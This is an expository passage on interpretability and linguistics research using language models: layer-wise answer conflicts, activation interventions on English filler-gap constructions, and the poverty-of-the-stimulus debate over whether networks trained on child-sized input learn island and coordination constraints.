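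Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for signs of a conflict between answers, as when many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before they settle on Springfield. They measured the probabilities of the two answers at every layer of 18 language models, with between 124 million and 405 billion weights. Their "change of mind" score is the gap between the strongest preference for the wrong answer at any layer and the final preference, with a final preference for the right answer counted as zero. If the log odds of Springfield against Chicago fell to a low of −2 in a middle layer and ended at +1, the score would be 2.

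In OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, the middle layers favoured the tempting wrong answer and the last layers favoured the right one. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong answer throughout, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, favoured the right answer throughout. Across models, scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer than for those without one, except for logic problems and sentences that contradict gender stereotypes.

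Hu and colleagues also had 56 people type the capitals and recorded how long they took, how many keys they pressed and how often they pressed backspace. They added published data on people's reaction times and mouse movements in other tasks. Combining a model's final probabilities with measures of how its probabilities changed between layers predicted the human data better than the final probabilities alone. The same approach worked for two image-recognition transformers.

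The result is evidence that people and transformers take longer to resolve some of the same questions, but weaker evidence that they resolve them in the same way. Chicago appears in far more texts than Springfield, so a network that refines a rough guess layer by layer might well start with Chicago, whatever people do. The tasks also involved facts, categories and logic rather than sentence processing. The largest models were not consistently the most human-like, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better performance forces convergence.

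### Editing a model's activations

Correlations can't show that a network uses the information researchers find in it. Researchers can test this with causal interventions, in which they change the network's activations and observe what happens to the output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses this method to test an old idea in linguistics.

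In "I know who the man liked", *who* stands for the person the man liked, although it comes before the verb. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place after *liked* the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain such gaps, and according to many theories they share an underlying structure. Boguraev and colleagues tested seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using pairs of sentences that require different continuations. The table shows six of the constructions and two controls.

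| Construction | With a gap | Next | Without a gap | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
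| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |
| Control: agreement | The boy that the man liked (no change in gap) | is | The boys that the man liked | are |
| Control: verb type | Last night some man ran (no gap) | . | Yesterday that boy liked | him |

The intervention works on the vector at one position in one layer. Suppose the model is processing "I know that the man liked". Call its vector at *the* b, for base, and call the vector at *the* in "I know who the man liked" s, for source. Boguraev and colleagues replaced b with

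b + (s·a − b·a) a

where a is a vector of length 1 that picks out a direction, and s·a and b·a measure how far s and b extend in that direction. With vectors of only two numbers, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 7). Then b·a = 2 and s·a = 5, so the new vector is b + 3a = (3.8, 3.4). It now extends 5 units along a, as s does, while the part of b at right angles to a stays the same. If a carries the information "there is a filler waiting for a gap", the model should now predict a full stop after *liked* and not *him*.

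The direction isn't known in advance, so the researchers found it by training. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only a, using 200 sentences and their partners, until the replacement changed the prediction as intended. They repeated this for every layer and each position from the filler onwards. Then they applied the directions to new sentences, including constructions not used in training, and measured how much more likely the intended continuation became.

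Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others. In sentences with a single clause, the effect on filler-gap constructions was significantly larger than on either control at every position. The controls were needed because a direction that only made a full stop more likely would also have worked on *ran* and *liked*. The transfer was weaker when one question was about a person and the other about a thing, a difference that standard accounts of English filler-gap sentences do not treat as important.

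Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, which suggests that the models process them partly with what they learned from common ones. Topicalization was an exception in the original results. It benefited little, which Boguraev and colleagues attribute to how little it resembles the common constructions, although *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives it as an example of a rarer construction that benefits. Directions learned from one-clause sentences lost much of their effect in the middle of two-clause sentences and recovered only towards the final verb. We would not expect this if the models applied a single rule in the same way in every clause.

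### What the intervention can and cannot establish

The experiment shows that the activations of Pythia models contain a direction that influences how the models continue several kinds of filler-gap sentence. This goes further than a good score on a grammar test, because the researchers changed this part of the activations and the output changed as predicted. The result also counts against the view that a model trained on strings must treat each construction as an unrelated pattern.

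Searching for the direction adds flexibility, much as fitting the linear map does in a brain score. Futrell and Mahowald, one of whom co-wrote the study, warn that an interpretability method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there. Boguraev and colleagues limited this freedom by searching for a single direction and testing it on new constructions. Running the same search on networks with random weights would be a further safeguard. The study also used simple English sentences built from templates, which are less varied than natural text.

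Even a perfect result would be about Pythia, because the experiment doesn't measure how people process these sentences. Linguists proposed the shared structure to explain which sentences speakers accept, so the result would show that the model agrees with a theory about human grammar. Sharing steps across constructions is also not unique to human language. When Kallini and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 models, they found much the same steps in models that learned a natural agreement rule and in models that learned a rule based on counting.

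Evidence from other networks is mixed. Katherine Howitt and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on particular filler-gap constructions and found that the networks generalised little to others. The researchers tested the networks' output, not their activations, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Applying the same intervention to recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same text would test more directly whether learners of different designs end up working the same way.

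People would need a different test, which structural priming could provide. Hearing a sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it again, and the effect is stronger if the words are also the same. Boguraev and colleagues compare their finding about people and things to this second effect, called the lexical boost. The pattern of transfer in Pythia therefore suggests that, in human speakers, common questions should prime pseudo-clefts more strongly than they prime topicalized sentences. If human priming followed the pattern across all seven constructions, including the exceptions, a coincidence would be much less likely than if the two agreed on a single effect.

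## What can a learner unlike us show about how people acquire language?

A language model can tell us something about how children learn language even if it works quite differently from a child. Many linguists hold that children are born with some knowledge of grammar, because what they hear could not teach them everything they come to know. This argument implies that no learner without such knowledge could learn the same things from the same input, so a single learner that did would be a counterexample, however it worked internally. The flexibility argument doesn't weaken this use of language models and may strengthen it. If the same architecture can learn backward text and protein sequences, its success with a rule of English is less likely to come from grammar built into its design.

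### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists call this reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Noam Chomsky introduced it more than 50 years ago, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Children who grow up with a language come to follow a certain rule.
2. A learner with no bias towards that rule would not arrive at it from the same input.
3. So children have a bias towards the rule from the start.

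The rule for English questions described earlier is a classic example. According to the argument, children hear too few questions like "Will the boy who can swim win?" to learn the rule from them.

Critics usually attack premise 2, because it is hard to know what a child's input could teach. Researchers have searched records of what children hear for sentences that reveal a rule. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, explain why such searches can mislead. A learner may use indirect evidence that nobody thought to look for, as Ahuja and colleagues' networks did when they learned the question rule from statements, or it may treat the few relevant sentences as noise. It would be more informative to give a child's input to a learner with no bias towards the rule and see what it learns. Older computer models couldn't do this,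 because those powerful enough to represent such rules couldn't handle millions of words. Neural networks can at least process that much text.

Lan and colleagues also leave open whether the bias is specific to language, so their conclusion would hold even if children expected nested patterns everywhere, in music as well as in sentences.

### What Schelling's model showed about segregation

The distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations clarifies what a counterexample of this kind can establish. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate the distinction with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Schelling placed two types of agent, represented by symbols or coins, on a grid. An agent moves unless at least a certain share of its neighbours, such as a third, are of its own type. With that threshold, an agent with eight neighbours stays if three are of its own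 type, even though it is in the minority. Yet the grid tends to separate into blocks of a single type, because when one agent leaves, its former neighbours of the same type have one fewer neighbour like them, and some of them move too.

Schelling's model undermined the common belief that segregated neighbourhoods must result from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination, even though he did not try to match it to any actual city. The model did not show how real cities became segregated, and discrimination may still have been the cause.

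In the same way, a network that learned a rule of grammar without innate grammar would show that children don't need innate grammar to learn that rule, but not that they lack it. Suzuki and Sugawara add that experts must find the model's scenario credible. For language acquisition, this mainly means the network should learn from the kind and amount of language a child encounters.

### Piantadosi's claim and Katzir's reply

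Piantadosi argues that LLMs undermine virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language. Their designers built in none of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary, yet LLMs learned to form questions and to link words that are far apart in a sentence. He writes that LLMs "essentially lay this issue to rest".

Piantadosi also answers Chomsky's argument that a child could not learn the values of a billion parameters in 100 million seconds, or about three years. He points out that the parameters are not independent, so one sentence with its subject before its verb can adjust millions of them at once. Chomsky faces the same problem with the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. The 3 billion base pairs of the human genome are too few to specify them all.

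Piantadosi concedes that LLMs learn from at least a few thousand times more language than children hear, mostly text from the internet. In 2023 he predicted that small changes to the architecture would allow networks to learn from much less.

The linguist Roni Katzir replied that year in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir 2023). Engineers built LLMs to be useful, he writes, so it would be as startling if they explained the mind as if a new drone solved an open problem about how birds fly. He gave ChatGPT pairs of sentences in which only one followed a rule about coordinated clauses, and it accepted the ones that broke the rule. He also argued that people who get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" often understand it when they have more time, but that extra time did not help ChatGPT. The objection about time holds up poorly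 now, because current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Most of Katzir's points count against Piantadosi's claim that LLMs are theories of human language. They don't affect the use of a network as a counterexample, which requires only that the network learn the rule. The point about coordinated clauses does affect it, because the network apparently had not learned the rule there.

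### Gaps and islands

The sentence "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" has a filler, *what*, and a gap after *devoured*. A filler can be a long way from its gap, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". But a filler outside certain parts of a sentence, which linguists call islands, cannot link to a gap inside them. English speakers reject "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night", where the gap is inside a relative clause. English has about a dozen kinds of island, and many other languages have similar ones. Children get little direct evidence about which sentences are impossible, so linguists have long regarded islands as good candidates for innate knowledge.

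*Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) tested whether networks could learn these patterns from text, using test sentences built in sets of four.

| | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler (*what*) | I know what the lion devoured yesterday | Ungrammatical: I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |
| No filler (*that*) | Ungrammatical: I know that the lion devoured yesterday | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |

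A model that has learned the link between fillers and gaps should assign a lower surprisal to *yesterday* right after *devoured* when the sentence contains *what*, and a higher surprisal to *the gazelle* in that position. Both differences should shrink inside an island.

Wilcox and colleagues tested two recurrent networks, GPT-2, GPT-3 and a baseline that counts sequences of up to five words. All four neural networks showed the expected pattern in simple sentences, but the baseline did not. The networks also learned most of the island constraints. The one with the least training data was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about eight years of a child's input, and it did about as well as GPT-3. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the poverty argument fails for this structure.

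### Sentences with two gaps

Lan and colleagues replied that the sentences were too simple. In some constructions, a gap that would normally be ungrammatical becomes acceptable if there is another gap elsewhere. When a filler links to a gap in one of two coordinated clauses, the other clause needs a gap too:

- I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.
- Ungrammatical: I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon.

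The linguist John Ross described this restriction in 1967, and Katzir tested ChatGPT on it. A learner that assumed one gap for each filler would get it wrong, because *who* already has its gap after *met*. Lan and colleagues also tested parasitic gaps, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". The gap after *talking to* is inside an island and is acceptable only because there is a second gap after *annoy*.

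They generated thousands of such sentences and checked whether each of seven networks gave *soon* a lower surprisal than *you* after *annoy*, by any margin. GPT-3 was right for 71.6% of the coordinated sentences and 40.9% of the parasitic gaps. The other networks scored at most 30.1% and 18.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so these networks usually favoured the wrong word.

A network might do this simply because *you* is a very common word. Lan and colleagues therefore added an easier test, which a network passes if a filler shifts its preference in the right direction. Suppose *soon* has a surprisal of 9 bits and *you* has 6 after "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy". After "I know that John met Bob recently and is going to annoy", *soon* has 12 bits and *you* still has 6. The network favours *you* both times, but by only 3 bits with the filler and 6 without it, so it passes.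 Even on this test, only GPT-3 and GPT-J, the two with the most training data, scored convincingly high.

### Two hundred extra sentences

The networks may have failed because the text lacked the evidence, as the poverty argument predicts, or because they were poor learners. To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues retrained one transformer on the same 90 million tokens of Wikipedia plus 200 template-generated sentences such as "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today".

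| Test | Wikipedia only | With extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated clauses, *soon* against *you* | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Coordinated clauses, easier test | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gaps, *soon* against *you* | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, easier test | 14.4% | 65.5% |

The transformer did better when it was trained on extra sentences that supplied the evidence, so Lan and colleagues tentatively concluded that ordinary text contains too little of it. They acknowledged that Wikipedia may contain other kinds of evidence that a better learner could use. They also trained only one network on the extra sentences, which had much in common with the test sentences, including the opening "I know who John".

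The transformer also needed only 200 sentences for the coordinated clauses, or about one every two weeks if spread over eight years. The poverty argument for this rule may therefore depend on whether children hear a suitable sentence that often, which researchers could estimate from recordings.

Later work has used the same method to test newer models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) explains the reasoning behind it. An LLM can stand in for the theory that children learn with no bias towards the rules of human language, though it is not itself a theory of the mind. If the LLM fails to learn those rules, the theory becomes less plausible. The paper compared eight models on coordinated clauses and parasitic gaps, and all except LLaMA favoured the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of sentence pairs.

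Suzuki and Sugawara cite a more positive result from a 2025 study by Johnsen, in which instruction-tuned models' judgements about parasitic gaps and question formation mostly reflected hierarchical structure. Katzir's 2023 observation about ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to what LLMs can learn. But we can infer little about children from these models, because the models learned from far more text than the amount of language a child encounters.

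### How much does a child hear?

Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about 10 million tokens a year. The table uses the slightly higher rate that Lan and colleagues assume, 30,000 words a day. The last row applies this rate to the largest training sets mentioned earlier.

| Training text | Size in tokens or words | Time a child would need to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
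| English Wikipedia sample | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| Largest current training sets | 15 trillion | About 1.4 million years |

Children also get information that text lacks, such as tone of voice and the sight of what people are talking about. A network trained on only as much language as a child hears may fail because it lacks this information. Lan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since networks learned the simpler filler-gap patterns from text alone.

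The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by age 12. The text includes speech to children, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the best entries in the first round came close to Llama 2 on tests of grammar and language understanding. However, many of them went through their text hundreds or thousands of times. A model that reads 100 million words 1,000 times has processed 100 billion words, nearly as many as were in GPT-3's training set. Kodner and colleagues also warn that networks can pass such tests by using accidental patterns in the sentences.

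The results on filler-gap sentences are weaker. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM text only partially learned the link between fillers and gaps, and often failed to capture island constraints.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Atrey Desai and Sathvik Nair looked for the point in training at which such a model develops a shared way of handling filler-gap sentences. They used the kind of intervention that Boguraev and colleagues had used on the Pythia models, with one common construction (questions) and one rare one (topicalization, as in "The author, the teacher liked"). Their score measures how far the intervention shifts the odds towards the intended next word. If the odds were 20 to 1 for *him* before the intervention and 20 to 1 for a question mark after it, the score would be about 6. They count scores above 8 as strong.

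After 10 million tokens, the scores were only about 3. Strong effects appeared after about 50 million, and by 100 million the score within questions was 10.6. Directions learned from one construction also worked on the other, but less well, with scores of 6.2 and 7.8. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months and have robust knowledge of them between three and five years old. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than a child.

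The size of this gap depends on how much children hear. Desai and Nair use an estimate that 10 million words match the input of a child aged between two and five. At 30,000 words a day, a child would have heard about 16 million words by 18 months and 50 million by the age of four and a half. At that rate, the model would still be later than children in showing the earliest signs of knowledge, but would reach robust knowledge at roughly the same point. The comparison is also indirect, because researchers measured toddlers' behaviour but the model's internal states.

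### Would success on a child's input mean that no bias is needed?

Kodner and colleagues argue that even a network that learned everything from a child's input would support the nativist side. Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve with limited data and computing time, shows that no feasible learner can master every possible pattern. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore consider only some patterns, or favour some over others. Piantadosi cites a proof that a learner can acquire any computable language from examples, but Kodner and colleagues reply that the learner in the proof relies on calculations that no computer can carry out.

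A successful network must have biases, but not every bias is innate grammar. Chomsky's followers have proposed specific principles, including island constraints, which limit the phrases that can contain a gap. Transformers' preference for linking nearby words is much more general. If a network with only such general preferences learned island constraints from the input a child receives, that result would refute the claim that children need those constraints at birth, but not the weaker claim that they need some bias.

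Defenders of innate grammar could answer that the network may have had a more specific bias that nobody noticed. As Kodner and colleagues put it, "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." Engineers have also spent years selecting architectures that do well on language. But there is evidence that transformers also learn unnatural rules, so their design is unlikely to contain a strict version of the natural ones.

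### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Premise 2 of the poverty argument says that no learner without a bias towards the rule could acquire it from a child's input. One genuine success would refute this claim, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next learner might succeed. The table illustrates this difference with invented probabilities, assuming that a researcher starts 50% confident in the claim and trains a network on a child-sized amount of text.

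| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network learns the rule | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Network fails | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Network fails, but learns the rule from a few extra examples | 0.95 | 0.3 | 76% |

The 0.05 is there because a network could pass the test by a shortcut. The 0.6 is there because today's networks may fail to learn things that a better learner could. Piantadosi likewise writes that current models set only a lower bound on what is possible. Lan and colleagues' retraining experiment moves their result from the second row towards the third, because a network that can learn the rule from a few examples is less likely to be the reason for the failure.

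The table doesn't apply to networks that have read trillions of words. Their success shows that a learner can pick up the rule from text, but a child's input could still be too small to learn it from. Their failure would be more informative, because it would suggest that evidence for the rule is rare even in enormous collections of text or that the architecture is badly suited to learning it.

### Rules that no language has

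Even a clear success would leave one of Katzir's objections unanswered. Many languages have the restriction on coordinated clauses, but no known language has the opposite one, which would allow a gap in one clause but not in both. Katzir also notes that words such as *every* and *most* never have certain meanings. No language has a word like *gleeb*, where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers, although the verb *outnumber* can express the same idea. Innate constraints would explain why these possibilities are missing, but a learner that can acquire almost any rule would not. A network is therefore a poor explanation of what languages have in common, even though the same flexibility makes it a good counterexample.

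Piantadosi doubts that many of the proposed universals are real, and argues that researchers would need about 500 independent languages to establish one, which is probably more than exist. He also points to research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last, which finds that weak preferences are often enough to produce stable patterns. On this account, learners could make the opposite restriction rare even if they were able to acquire it. Researchers could test this by training a series of networks, each on text that the previous one produced, and checking whether a language that starts with the opposite restriction loses it.
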